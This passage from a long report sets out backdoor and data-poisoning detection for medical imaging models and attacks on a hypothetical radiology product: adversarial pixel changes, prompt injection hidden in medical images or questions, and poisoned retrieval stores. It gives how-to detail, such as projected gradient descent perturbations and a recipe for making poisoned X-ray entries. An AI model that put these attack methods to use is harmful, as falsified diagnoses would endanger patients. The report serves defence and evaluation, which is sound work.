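2. For all images with the same label, compute the features R(x) and subtract their average.
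3. Find v, the direction along which these features vary most.
4. Give each image the score ((R(x) − average) · v)², which is large if the image lies far out along v.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images expected, and retrain from scratch.

The method works because training amplifies the trigger. When Tran and colleagues ran the same search on raw pixels, the signal was too weak to find. Let ε be the poisoned share of the images with one label, and d the distance between the average features of the poisoned and the clean images. The poison then adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line between the two averages. If this added variance clearly exceeds the natural variance, which is at most σ² in any direction, v points towards the poison. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the two groups almost completely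 when d² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a public set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. In each test, they marked 250 or 500 pictures from one class and added them under the label of another. Before removal, the attack success rate was between 74% and nearly 100%. One round of removal left no poisoned pictures in more than half of the main tests. In the worst case, 57 of 250 remained, but retraining still cut the attack success rate to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a model trained only on clean data. The defender doesn't know which label the attacker chose, so the algorithm removes pictures from all ten classes. With 250 poisoned pictures, it discards 3,750, of which at least 3,500 are clean.

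The method assumes that the defender can estimate the maximum number of poisoned images and that the attacker lets them stand out in the features. Both assumptions are less safe for a large medical dataset. If 180,000 of the collapsed-lung product's images are normal, 250 poisoned ones make up 0.14% of that label, whereas Tran and colleagues poisoned 5% or 10%. Their formula guarantees separation at a distance of about 11σ when 5% of the images are poisoned, but at 0.14% the guarantee requires about 66σ. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may well work at shorter distances, though the CIFAR-10 results don't show that it does.

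Attackers can also make poisoned images harder to detect by keeping their features close to those of clean images, as *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes. Each test used 800 images of one class, 100 of them poisoned. The spectral method found none of the poisoned images in most tests and almost half in only one, even though the experimenters had specified which class to search.

### Activation clustering

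*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from similar features but looks for groups among them. A poisoned detector labels both a healthy lung and a marked collapsed lung "normal", but for different reasons, so their features in its last hidden layer differ. For each label, the method compresses these features to about ten numbers per image and splits the images into two groups with k-means. K-means places two centres, assigns each image to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

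K-means always returns two groups, even from clean data, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of deciding:

- **Size.** Poisoned labels mostly split in proportion to the poison, for example 15% and 85%. Clean labels split more evenly, although the worst were 70/30.
- **Silhouette score.** For each image, this compares the average distance a to its own group with the average distance b to the other group, as (b − a)/max(a, b). Clean labels scored 0.11 or less and most poisoned ones at least 0.15, but two poisoned labels scored only 0.10 and 0.09.
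- **Reclassification.** The defender retrains the model without the suspicious group and lets the new model classify it. If most of the group gets a different label, it is probably poison. This worked best.

Clustering separated poisoned handwritten digits from clean ones with nearly 100% accuracy when 10% of the data under each label was poisoned. It made no mistakes on traffic signs or film reviews. The method needs no trusted data, but it assumes that the attacker can't influence training and has poisoned less than half of the data under a label.

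Like the spectral method, clustering probably works less well when the poison is a tiny share of a label. K-means favours the split that removes the most variation. Separating the poison removes ε(1 − ε)d², where ε is the poisoned share and d is the distance between the average poisoned and clean images. Cutting an ordinary bell-shaped group with standard deviation σ down the middle removes about 0.64σ². Separating the poison therefore removes more only if d exceeds about 2.7σ when 10% of a label is poisoned, or about 21σ when 0.14% is. This rough calculation suggests that, at 0.14%, k-means would divide the healthy lungs in two and leave the poisoned images inside one half.

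*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that poisoned and clean images don't separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single altered pixel on CIFAR-10. However, Tran and colleagues' successful tests included single-pixel triggers, so the two methods may fail on different attacks, which is a reason to run both.

### A combined detector on chest X-rays

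*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) combines two detection methods and tests the combination on medical images. Half of each image's score is its spectral rank within its label, and the other half is a yes-or-no flag from k-means clustering. The clustering step flags the smaller group only if it holds at most 35% of the label's images, because it would otherwise flag images in every clean label. The medical dataset was PneumoniaMNIST, which has 4,708 chest X-rays shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. Tamang marked 1%, 5% or 10% of the training images, labelled them "normal", and trained five models at each percentage. Tamang also used CIFAR-10 as a comparison.

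The table shows the share of poisoned images that clustering flagged. For the other two methods, it shows the probability that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Data and dose | Attack success | Spectral | Clustering | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 1% | 98.9% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| Chest X-rays, 5% | 99.9% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
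| Chest X-rays, 10% | 100% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

The X-ray rows probably make fusion look better than it is. Because Tamang ranks images within their own label, the oddest clean image among the pneumonia X-rays ranks as high as a poisoned one among the normal X-rays. With this ranking, even a spectral method that placed every poisoned image above every clean image of the same label would score only about 0.90 at the 10% dose, almost exactly what Tamang measured. Much of the gain from fusion may therefore come from correcting the ranking. Clustering alone was close to perfect. In the one run that Tamang reports in detail, counting only images that both methods flagged reduced the share of poisoned images found from 100% to 61.7%, and it could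 not reduce false alarms because clustering alone had none.

In the last row, where poisoned images made up half of the target label, the backdoor worked and both detection methods failed completely. Tamang suggests, but did not confirm, that the clustering method's 35% limit suppressed the alarm, and doesn't explain the spectral method's failure. Judging by the formula, the spectral method probably failed because clean images lie εd from the label's overall average and poisoned ones lie (1 − ε)d from it, so at ε = 0.5 the distances, and therefore the scores, are equal. A manufacturer with 200,000 images won't see half of a label poisoned, but a hospital adapting a model to a few hundred local cases might.

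Clustering raised no false alarms on clean X-rays. On clean CIFAR-10 data, three of the five training runs raised none, while the other two flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 pictures. Tamang doesn't know why. If 3% of its X-rays were wrongly flagged, the collapsed-lung manufacturer would have 6,000 clean X-rays to review, and repeating the training might make the alarm disappear. Tamang's tests also used a visible mark and an attacker who didn't try to evade the detectors.

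### Cleaning a dataset from a few confirmed examples

SAGE, the method that Han and colleagues propose, takes on the clean-label attacks that human reviewers miss. It needs a few images that experts have already confirmed as clean or poisoned. On CIFAR-10, there were 22, two clean pictures from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A network that Han and colleagues trained on a different picture collection measures how similar each remaining image is to these examples. The estimated probability that an image is poisoned is

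Σ exp(τ·s_j)·g_j / Σ exp(τ·s_j),

where s_j is the similarity to confirmed example j, g_j is 1 if that example is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ sets how strongly the closest examples dominate. SAGE discards every image that scores 0.5 or more. It fits nothing to the 22 examples, so it can't overfit them.

Han and colleagues first tested attacks without a trigger, which aim to make the model misread one chosen picture. On average, SAGE found 480 to 500 of the 500 poisoned pictures among 50,000. It discarded 769 to 995 pictures, of which 35% to 51% were clean. The attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials without SAGE and in at most 5% with it. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points.

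Clean-label backdoors were harder to defend against. SAGE reduced the attack success rates of four of them from between 90% and 94% to 13%, 27%, 34% and 46%. Activation clustering cut one of the four to 4% but had almost no effect on the other three. FLARE, a competing method, got all four below 11%, but the resulting models classified only 46% to 55% of ordinary pictures correctly. A low attack success rate after cleaning therefore means little unless the manufacturer also states how much data it discarded and how accuracy changed.

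SAGE assumes that the confirmed labels are right, that the attacker's images resemble one another, and that the defender already holds two confirmed poisoned images. It is therefore better suited to removing poisoned data after some has been found than to detecting it in the first place. An audit could supply the two images if the reviewer recognised them, since a random 2,400 of the collapsed-lung images would include at least two poisoned ones about 80% of the time. The confirmed clean images need to cover every class, because SAGE discarded roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean images when they were selected at random, several times as many as when every class was covered. Han and colleagues haven't tested SAGE on medical images and say that it may perform worse on them.

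### Robust aggregation in federated learning

In federated learning, the manufacturer never sees the images, so it has to judge the model changes that each hospital sends back. Robust aggregation replaces the plain average of these changes with a rule that one participant can't easily skew. Suppose 11 of 12 hospitals want to raise a weight by about 0.02 and a dishonest one sends 5.0. The average is 0.435, while the median is still 0.02. The median stays close to the honest value as long as fewer than half of the hospitals are dishonest and the attack is crude.

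A patient attacker can get past the median by sending 0.03 every time. Abtahi and colleagues list robust aggregation as the primary defence for their federated scenario and give it "critical" priority, but elsewhere in the same article they call it inadequate against sophisticated strategies. A simple rule that stops crude attacks is still worth having, but a manufacturer shouldn't present it as a solution. The median also ignores honest changes from a hospital that treats an unusual population, which may make the model less suitable for those patients.

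*SCRUB-FL* (2026) describes a different approach, in which each hospital runs the spectral analysis on its own images before sharing anything. This respects privacy and would catch a technician acting alone, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest hospital, because each hospital reports its own results.

### Testing the finished model

The most useful final test is on images from hospitals that supplied no training data, with results by patient group. The manufacturer should also run the old and new versions on the same images and have a radiologist look at every case where they disagree. It can also test its checks by planting poison, as in Tamang's experiment. To do this, it would mark some images in a copy of the training data, keep the list from whoever runs the checks, train on that copy, and count how many of the marked images they find. The collapsed-lung manufacturer should plant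 about 250, because a test with 10% poison would make the checks look more effective than they are.

Abtahi and colleagues propose extending the comparison of versions into permanent monitoring, with a framework called MEDLEY. For a radiology product, it would run the current version beside the two before it and other vendors' models, and flag unusual patterns of disagreement, since an attacker who poisoned one dataset would corrupt only some of the models. However, some disagreement is normal, and even expert panels of radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases. If 4% is usual, 10,000 X-rays produce about 400 disagreements, and a backdoor that misses 15 small collapses in elderly women adds 15 more, which is within the range of chance. The extra misses would be obvious only to someone who looked at elderly women separately. Older versions don't help if they were trained on the same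 poisoned images. Abtahi and colleagues describe the proposal as unvalidated and have not estimated its cost or the number of alerts.

For language models, a manufacturer can check the output against known facts. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* describes a check in which GPT-4 breaks each generated passage into statements of the form "origin, relationship, target", such as a drug, "treats" and a disease. The check then looks up each statement in a knowledge graph, a database of such links. The graph has 21,706 concepts and 416,302 links that software extracted from medical papers. A second model matches different wordings of the same concept. The check flags any statement with no counterpart in the graph as possible misinformation. According to the trade article *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, it could catch around nine-tenths of the harmful content.

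The result depends heavily on the graph. The researchers also tried the Unified Medical Language System, a large official vocabulary, but it contained only about 11% of the true relationships and had no path from appendicitis to appendectomy. The check would also flag a true statement about a new drug until somebody added it to the graph. It can't catch advice that is correct in general but wrong for the patient, or a draft report that omits a collapsed lung. If software builds the graph from published papers, the graph could include claims from false papers. Yang, Xu and colleagues investigate this possibility in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*.

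### Attackers who know the defence

Nearly all the detection rates above come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector being tested. In 2018, Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker who controls only the data to evade activation clustering. Such confidence can quickly prove wrong: a year later, hidden-trigger images defeated a different detector, the spectral method. Han and colleagues describe the most direct attack on SAGE, which is to make the poisoned images differ from each other, but they did not test it.

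Whether this matters depends on the attacker. A radiographer who slips images into an export can't see the detector's features and would struggle to imitate clean ones, but an employee of the manufacturer or a supplier could do both. Caps, provenance records and random audits work best against such an employee because they don't depend on what the poison looks like. An attacker who knows that the manufacturer will inspect 2,400 random images still doesn't know which ones, although a clean-label image may pass inspection.

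### Rare diseases that look like outliers

Detectors that remove unusual images may also remove clean images from unusual patients. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one "pets" class and still found nearly all the poisoned images, and Chen and colleagues had similar success after merging three digits. These tests show that a mixed class doesn't hide poison, but not whether the detectors would remove a small, clean group, since cats and dogs were equally common.

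The collapsed-lung product's 300 images of small collapses in elderly women are such a group. With an assumed limit of 250 poisoned images, the spectral method would delete 375 images from the "collapsed lung" label whether or not anyone had poisoned it. If most of the 300 were among them, the manufacturer would create the same blind spot as an attacker. The reclassification test could make this worse, because a detector trained without small collapses may well classify them as normal, and the test would count that as proof of poisoning.

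A manufacturer should never delete flagged images automatically. A radiologist should read them first, and whoever removes any should count the removed images by diagnosis, age and sex.

### What to record

Each control should produce a number that another person could reproduce. A detection rate means little without the type of attack, the number of planted images and the share they make up of all images with the same label. The record should also include failures, as Tamang's does.

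| Control | Results to record |
|---|---|
| Provenance | Share of training images with a complete record; largest number from one hospital and from one person |
| Hashes | Where and when the hospital computes them; mismatches found and how the manufacturer resolved them |
| Audit | Sample size and how the manufacturer drew it; wrong labels found; share of planted poison that reviewers recognised |
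| Spectral signatures, clustering or SAGE | Assumed limit on poisoned images; images flagged and removed, by label, hospital and patient group; false alarms on clean data over several training runs |
| Planted-poison test | Type of attack and number of images; attack success and ordinary accuracy before and after cleaning |
| Robust aggregation | Rule used; number of dishonest hospitals it can tolerate; accuracy at each hospital compared with plain averaging |
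| Comparison of versions or models | Normal rate of disagreement; rate for each patient group; cases reviewed and their outcome |
| Knowledge-graph check | Graph and its date; share of planted false statements caught; share of true statements flagged |

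## Attacks through the inputs of a product in use

A detector trained only on clean, correctly labelled images can still misread an X-ray if someone alters the image before the detector receives it. An attacker can also target the text that the collapsed-lung product's language model reads and the retrieval store it searches, which hospital staff can edit. These attacks happen after training and leave the product's files untouched, so checking the training data and the update package's signature would not reveal them.

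### How a small change misleads a detector

To make an adversarial example, the attacker turns training around. Training keeps the image fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase it. In symbols, the attacker looks for the change δ that achieves

max L(f(x + δ), y), with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

Here x is the image, f(x) is the detector's output, y is the correct label, and L is the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. The limit ε keeps the change hard to see. Researchers usually scale brightness from 0 to 1 and write ε as a fraction of 255, so ε = 1/255 allows a change of one level on the 256-level scale of ordinary image files.

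Suppose a simple detector multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results to get a score z, and turns z into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The X-ray has a million pixels, and every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. An X-ray of a collapsed lung scores z = 2.94, so p = 0.95. An attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by one level and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by one level. Each change lowers z by about 0.000004, and together the million changes lower it by 3.92. The new score is −0.98, p falls to 0.27, and the product no longer flags the patient, although the X-ray would look the same to a radiologist.

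Real detectors do more than add up pixels, so the attacker has to find the harmful direction step by step. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, a study of programs that read heart tracings, names projected gradient descent as the most common algorithm for this. The algorithm calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, moves each pixel a small step in that direction, brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε back within that limit, and repeats.

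An attacker who has the model file can calculate these directions exactly. Without the file, the attacker can work on a copy of the model, or estimate the directions by submitting many slightly different versions of an image and comparing the answers. An attacker can also compute a single pattern that misleads a network when added to almost any input. Someone who controlled a hospital's image server could prepare such a pattern once and add it to every X-ray that passed through.

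### Why ordinary noise is a different problem

If the million one-level changes in the example had random signs, most would cancel out, and z would typically move by about 0.004. The deliberate change moves it about a thousand times as far. A manufacturer that adds random noise to its test images and finds no loss of accuracy has therefore learned almost nothing about whether its product can resist attacks.

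A new X-ray machine can reduce a detector's accuracy without any attack, because it may change the contrast or sharpness of every image by far more than one brightness level. This happens much more often than an attack, and the right way to test for it is with images from machines that supplied no training data. A detector can pass that test and still fail against an adversarial example, which is designed to mislead it. It can also resist adversarial examples but lose accuracy on a new machine, so a manufacturer should report the two results separately.

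### Billing fraud and the first medical examples

Most early research on adversarial examples used everyday photographs, according to *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019). *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) brought the subject to the attention of doctors and policymakers. According to Cosmos' *Researchers warn medical AI is vulnerable to attack*, the team altered pictures of benign moles so that an algorithm diagnosed them as malignant with 100% confidence. A product that sent only its uncertain cases to a doctor would not have sent these.

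The team's main concern was fraud. In the United States, insurers and government programmes often pay for a procedure only if the patient meets set criteria. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of such attacks on eye-care software, gives a hypothetical example based on such rules. If an algorithm decides whether a scan meets the criteria, a clinic could alter the scan to get paid. Text can also be manipulated. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* describes a hypothetical program that rates patients' risk of opioid abuse, and notes that carefully chosen synonyms can be enough to mislead a program that analyses text.

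Fraud differs from sabotage because the attacker is the person who is supposed to submit the image. They don't have to break into the clinic's systems, and the doctor who would normally catch a wrong answer may be the one who wants it. The review also gives technical reasons why medical AI is vulnerable. Hospitals take images in a standardised way, so an alteration doesn't have to keep working when the lighting or position changes. Many medical models share the same basic structure, so an attack on one may work on another. Experts also often disagree about difficult cases, which makes it hard to show that an answer was wrong.

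In 2019 nobody had identified such an attack in health care. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), where some of the team worked, wrote that adversarial examples had not yet had a significant impact outside research. The case for concern about pixel attacks on a product like the collapsed-lung detector still rests mainly on laboratory work and on attackers' motive.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection, an attack on language models, takes much less skill. The attacker hides nothing technical in the input, but simply places instructions in a document or other material that the product passes to the model. The product sends the model the manufacturer's instructions, the user's question and any documents the product has looked up as a single sequence of tokens. The model has learned to follow instructions, but nothing in the sequence reliably separates them from material that it should only read.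 Models that accept images convert them into the same kind of input, so words inside a scan can work as instructions too.

The most widely quoted test on medical advice, *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025), used 12 written patient conversations in which a harmful recommendation was possible, such as an opioid for a headache. The researchers ran each conversation three times on each of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-flash-lite and Claude-3-haiku, with and without an injection, for a total of 108 attacked and 108 ordinary conversations. The injected text either gently encouraged the model to make the harmful recommendation or presented invented studies and guidelines that supported it.

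The models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 ordinary ones. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-flash-lite made it in every attacked conversation, and Claude-3-haiku in 30 of 36. Two exchanges later, 75 of the 108 attacked conversations still contained the harmful advice. The article reports a success rate of 91.7% for the most dangerous scenarios and 93.3% for the next level down, but its list of scenarios implies that the two figures are swapped.

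All three were small, cheap models, so Lee and colleagues also tried one scenario, thalidomide for a pregnant woman with nausea, on the leading models of October 2025. The attack worked in five of five runs on GPT-5, five of five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as about 48%, and four out of five with anything from 28% to over 99%. The results show that stronger models were vulnerable, but there were too few runs to rank them.

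The test on the leading models is also limited because it simulated an attacker who already had malicious code in the user's browser, such as a compromised extension. The code added hidden instructions to the user's first message before it reached the model. An attacker with that much control could usually change the answer on the screen instead. Injection is more worrying when the attacker can hide the instructions in something they can send openly.

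### Instructions hidden in medical images

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested attacks through a model's inputs in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*. They collected 18 images from patients with confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and microscope slides. They asked four general-purpose models to describe each image, and in 594 attacks added an instruction to ignore the tumour. They put the instruction in the accompanying text, in the image itself, or in an image shown just before it.

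| Model | Tumours missed without attack | Tumours missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Tiny or low-contrast lettering, which a person would easily overlook, worked about as well as large lettering on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but low contrast weakened the attack on the two Claude models. Clusmann and colleagues define the attack success rate as roughly the difference between the two columns, which gives 67% for GPT-4o. Other studies count every attempt that produced the output the attacker wanted, which would give 89%. Success rates from different studies are directly comparable only if the studies use the same definition.

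These models were already too poor at finding tumours for any hospital to rely on, so the size of the change is the more useful result. Because all 18 images contained cancer, the study measured missed tumours and can't show whether an injection could make a model report a tumour in a healthy patient.

Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) filled part of that gap in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*. They used 100 clips of surgical video and eight tasks, such as spotting a needle or a polyp, and placed false text in the question or the picture.

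| Model | Accuracy without attack | False text in the question | False text throughout the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |

Text that appeared only at the start or end of a clip did less harm, lowering Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy to 71% or 73%. In separate tests, a caption denying any bleeding lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on clips with visible bleeding from 100% to 57%. A caption claiming bleeding lowered Qwen's accuracy on clips without any from 70% to 3%. Each bleeding test used only ten clips, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

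Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help. Qwen's accuracy under attack rose from 42% to 67%, but GPT-o4-mini-high's fell from 50% to 37%. The models also made mistakes in the intermediate steps, for example about how the blood was flowing, before reaching the wrong conclusion.

Both the bleeding captions and Lee and colleagues' invented guidelines were false statements, not commands. A defence that stopped a model from obeying commands in documents would not stop it from relying on false statements in them.

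### Poisoned retrieval stores

A false document in a retrieval store can affect the answer to every later question that retrieves it. To answer a question, the product converts it into a list of numbers (an embedding), finds the entries with the most similar embeddings, and gives them to the language model along with the question. An attacker therefore has to write an entry that the search will select and the model will treat as true.

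Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied stores that pair medical images with reports. (A different group studied poisoned fine-tuning.) They assumed an attacker who does not know what users will ask but has a sample of images similar to those in the store. Because chest X-rays look alike, their embeddings form dense clusters. The team found 40 clusters, chose one image for each, and used projected gradient descent to alter its pixels and move its embedding towards the cluster's centre. They limited the change to each pixel to 16/255, about 6% of the brightness range. They then had GPT-5 rewrite the attached report to be misleading but clinically plausible, because models tend to correct obvious errors.

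The poisoned entries made up less than 1% of the store. In one illustration, which seems to describe a single image, the share of queries that returned the poisoned image among the top five results rose from 0.01% to 5%. On a collection of chest X-rays, at least one poisoned entry appeared in the top five for 75.9% of queries, and a poisoned entry ranked first for 32.6%. The figures are compatible, since 40 entries that each reached 5% of queries would fill an average of two of the top five places. Estimating the gradient from queries alone worked nearly as well as knowing the search model's weights. Preparing all 40 images took about three hours on one machine.

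Across five language models and five datasets, the attack reduced performance by 8.78% on average. The average is modest partly because the models in that test received only the top entry for each query, which was usually genuine. The damage was greater when a poisoned entry was retrieved. On multiple-choice questions about one X-ray collection, GPT-5 scored 81% with a clean store, after adjustment for guessing, and 44% on the questions for which the search retrieved a poisoned entry. The second figure covers a different and possibly harder set of questions, so the attack may not account for the whole drop.

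Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, simulated a much cruder attack that poisoned 15% or 35% of the store. They assumed a system that accepts regular additions from users or automatic feeds. The table shows F1 scores when the attacker poisoned both images and text. F1 combines the share of positive answers that were right with the share of actual positive cases that the model found.

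| Model and X-ray collection | No store | Clean store | 15% poisoned | 35% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med-1.5, IU X-ray | 58.00 | 79.02 | 59.26 | 51.36 |
| LLaVA-Med-1.5, MIMIC-CXR | 88.37 | 91.45 | 80.99 | 74.93 |
| Qwen-VL, IU X-ray | 53.63 | 72.46 | 65.24 | 57.35 |
| Qwen-VL, MIMIC-CXR | 75.54 | 85.98 | 78.25 | 68.19 |

With 35% of entries poisoned, three of the four combinations did worse than with no store. The tables are the better source for the numbers, because the article's text gives a precision of 47.08 as the F1 score. The tests, which all poisoned at least 15% of entries, do not support the article's conclusion that a single poisoned entry can steer the output. A hospital would probably notice if somebody had corrupted a third of its guidelines, so the simulation is better evidence of what happens when a store is neglected than of what a careful attacker could do.

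### What the attacker has to reach

Each attack needs access to a different part of the hospital, which largely determines who could carry it out.

| Attack | Where the attacker acts | What the attacker must know about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Altered pixels | The X-ray machine, network or archive; in fraud, the attacker's own clinic | The weights, a good copy, or the answers to many queries |
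| Text hidden in an image | Any image the model will read, including a disc from another clinic | Very little |
| Text added to a question | The user's browser, a plug-in or the connection to the model | Very little |
| False entry in the store | An account with editing rights, or a document that the hospital imports | What a typical entry looks like |

Clusmann and colleagues point out that patients often bring scans from outside practices on unprotected discs. Someone could add text to such a scan without breaking into the hospital's systems. Zhang and colleagues consider the most likely point of attack in the operating room to be the link between the camera unit and the computer running the model, especially when that computer is in the cloud.

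For the collapsed-lung product, hidden text in an X-ray would not work as an instruction to the detector, which was not trained to follow instructions. Attackers can reach the language model mainly through the guidelines in its store. If the manufacturer later let the language model read the X-rays directly, attackers could also reach it through the images, and the manufacturer would need to add a row to the threat model.

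### Adversarial training and its cost

The best-known defence against altered pixels is adversarial training. For every training image, the program first searches for the most harmful change within ε and then adjusts the weights so that the detector reads the altered image correctly. In symbols, training looks for weights θ that minimise the average of

max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), with |δ_i| ≤ ε.

The detector loses accuracy because it can no longer rely on any pattern that an attacker could create or erase within ε, even a useful one. The sign of a small collapsed lung can be one faint line near the ribs, so a detector trained against large changes might become worse at the cases that radiologists find hardest. Nobody has measured this for the invented product, and a manufacturer would have to test it on small collapses separately.

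Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, report that adversarial training on skin images cut the success of evasion attacks by 58%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 12% and made training take 1.8 times as long. These figures are weak evidence. The only attack described in the methods section is a poisoning tool, so it is unclear how they measured evasion. They also say, in a single sentence, that a combined defence kept 89% of the original accuracy and lost only 3%. The training time is suspiciously low as well, since searching for each harmful change in ten steps would take roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

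Even so, if the collapsed-lung detector's accuracy fell by 12 points, it would misread about 1,200 more of every 10,000 X-rays in routine use, to guard against an attack that may never come. When a radiologist reads every image anyway, the protection isn't worth that loss. It could be worth a smaller loss in a product that approves payments or clears normal scans without a human reader. The protection also applies only to changes of roughly the kind and size used in training.

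### Checking inputs and limiting what the model can do

*Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* groups defences into changing the data, changing the model, and adding other models that detect attacks. Changing the data includes compressing or smoothing an image before the detector processes it, which blurs the attacker's pattern but may also blur the edge of the lung. A digital signature that the X-ray machine adds to each image is more dependable against tampering on the network, because even a tiny change to the image makes the signature invalid. The signature doesn't help if the attacker controls the machine or runs the clinic.

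Hidden text is easier to look for, because software can read any lettering in an image and compare it with the few labels that belong there, such as the patient's name and the left or right marker. Lettering too faint for the software to detect may still influence the model, so the manufacturer should test the software on lettering of the same contrast and size as an attacker would use.

Separating instructions from data is harder. A developer can mark a document in the input and tell the model not to obey anything in it, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will comply. Clusmann and colleagues tested three safeguards: telling the model to behave ethically, having a second copy of the model look for malicious content, and combining the two. None worked for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instruction cut successful attacks from 64.8% to 27.8%. *AI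 chatbots spread medical misinformation, Mount Sinai finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that a one-sentence warning about possibly inaccurate information lowered chatbots' error rate on questions containing made-up medical terms. Those questions contained mistakes, not hidden commands, and a lower error rate is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying.

The manufacturer has more control over what happens to the model's output. In the collapsed-lung product, the detector's flag should go straight to the radiologist's list, so that the language model cannot remove it. Ordinary software can also block any draft that omits a collapse the detector has found. These safeguards work even when an injection succeeds, but they protect only the facts the manufacturer thought to check.

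### Controlling the store

Seven filters did little against the carefully made entries in the 2026 retrieval study by Yang, Zheng and colleagues. The best, which discards entries whose image and text don't match, reduced the share of queries with a poisoned entry in the top five results from 75.9% to 57.9%. The other six left it above 70%. The poisoned entries sat in the middle of the clusters, so filters that look for outliers missed them. Two doctoral students in medicine also struggled to find the poisoned reports in a set of 200. Their average F1 score was 0.09 when 1% were poisoned and 0.49 when 10% were. Practising radiologists who could also see the images might do better.

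It therefore makes more sense to control who can add entries than to rely on recognising bad ones. For a store of hospital guidelines, which changes slowly, a few named editors and a second person's approval for each change would be enough. Text from patients or outside clinics should go into a separate collection that the model can't cite as a guideline. Zuo and colleagues recommend signed logs of where each entry came from, the ability to restore an earlier version immediately, and a right for clinicians to veto a retrieved document. They did not test these measures, but the first two also help with honest mistakes, such as an outdated dosage table. A product that imports thousands of new image and report pairs every week can't have each one approved, and its manufacturer should disclose that pairs are added without individual approval.

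### Clinician review

Clusmann and colleagues want human experts to check critical decisions, which is probably the strongest protection for the collapsed-lung product. The check is stronger if radiologists look at the X-ray before reading the draft, because they may look less carefully once they have read "no collapsed lung". A surgeon in the middle of an operation has little time to check the output at all. Lee and colleagues tested the models without any clinician, which matches a chatbot that patients use at home, but the 94.4% they report does not predict how many patients in a supervised clinic would receive the wrong drug.

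Manufacturers should measure how well clinician review catches errors before counting it as a safeguard. They could give radiologists a mix of correct and manipulated draft reports and count how many errors the radiologists catch under normal time pressure.

### Reporting robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs altered by a stated attack of a stated strength. A claim of "90% robust accuracy" is uninformative without those details, because almost any detector can reach 90% against a weak enough attack.

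The choice of denominator can also make a product look better. Suppose a detector reads 9,500 of 10,000 test X-rays correctly, and an attack makes it misread 1,900 of those. It still reads 7,600 of the 10,000 correctly, so its robust accuracy is 76%. The manufacturer could truthfully claim that 80% of the attacks failed, but that figure leaves out the 500 images the detector misread before the attack. The manufacturer should also report missed collapses and false alarms separately, because the harm they cause is very different.

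The number of attempts matters because attackers can try again. If each attempt on an image succeeds with probability s, and the attempts are independent, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)^k. With s = 30% and k = 10, this probability is 97%. Real attempts on the same image are rarely independent, so the tester should make all ten and count the image as correct only if the detector withstands every one.

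The tester must also say whether the attacker knew the defence. A filter that smooths images may defeat an attack designed for the unfiltered detector but fail against one designed with the filter in mind. The tester can check the attack itself by raising ε to 128/255. At that strength the attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so accuracy has to fall to the level of guessing. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty and good results at lower strengths are not evidence of resilience.

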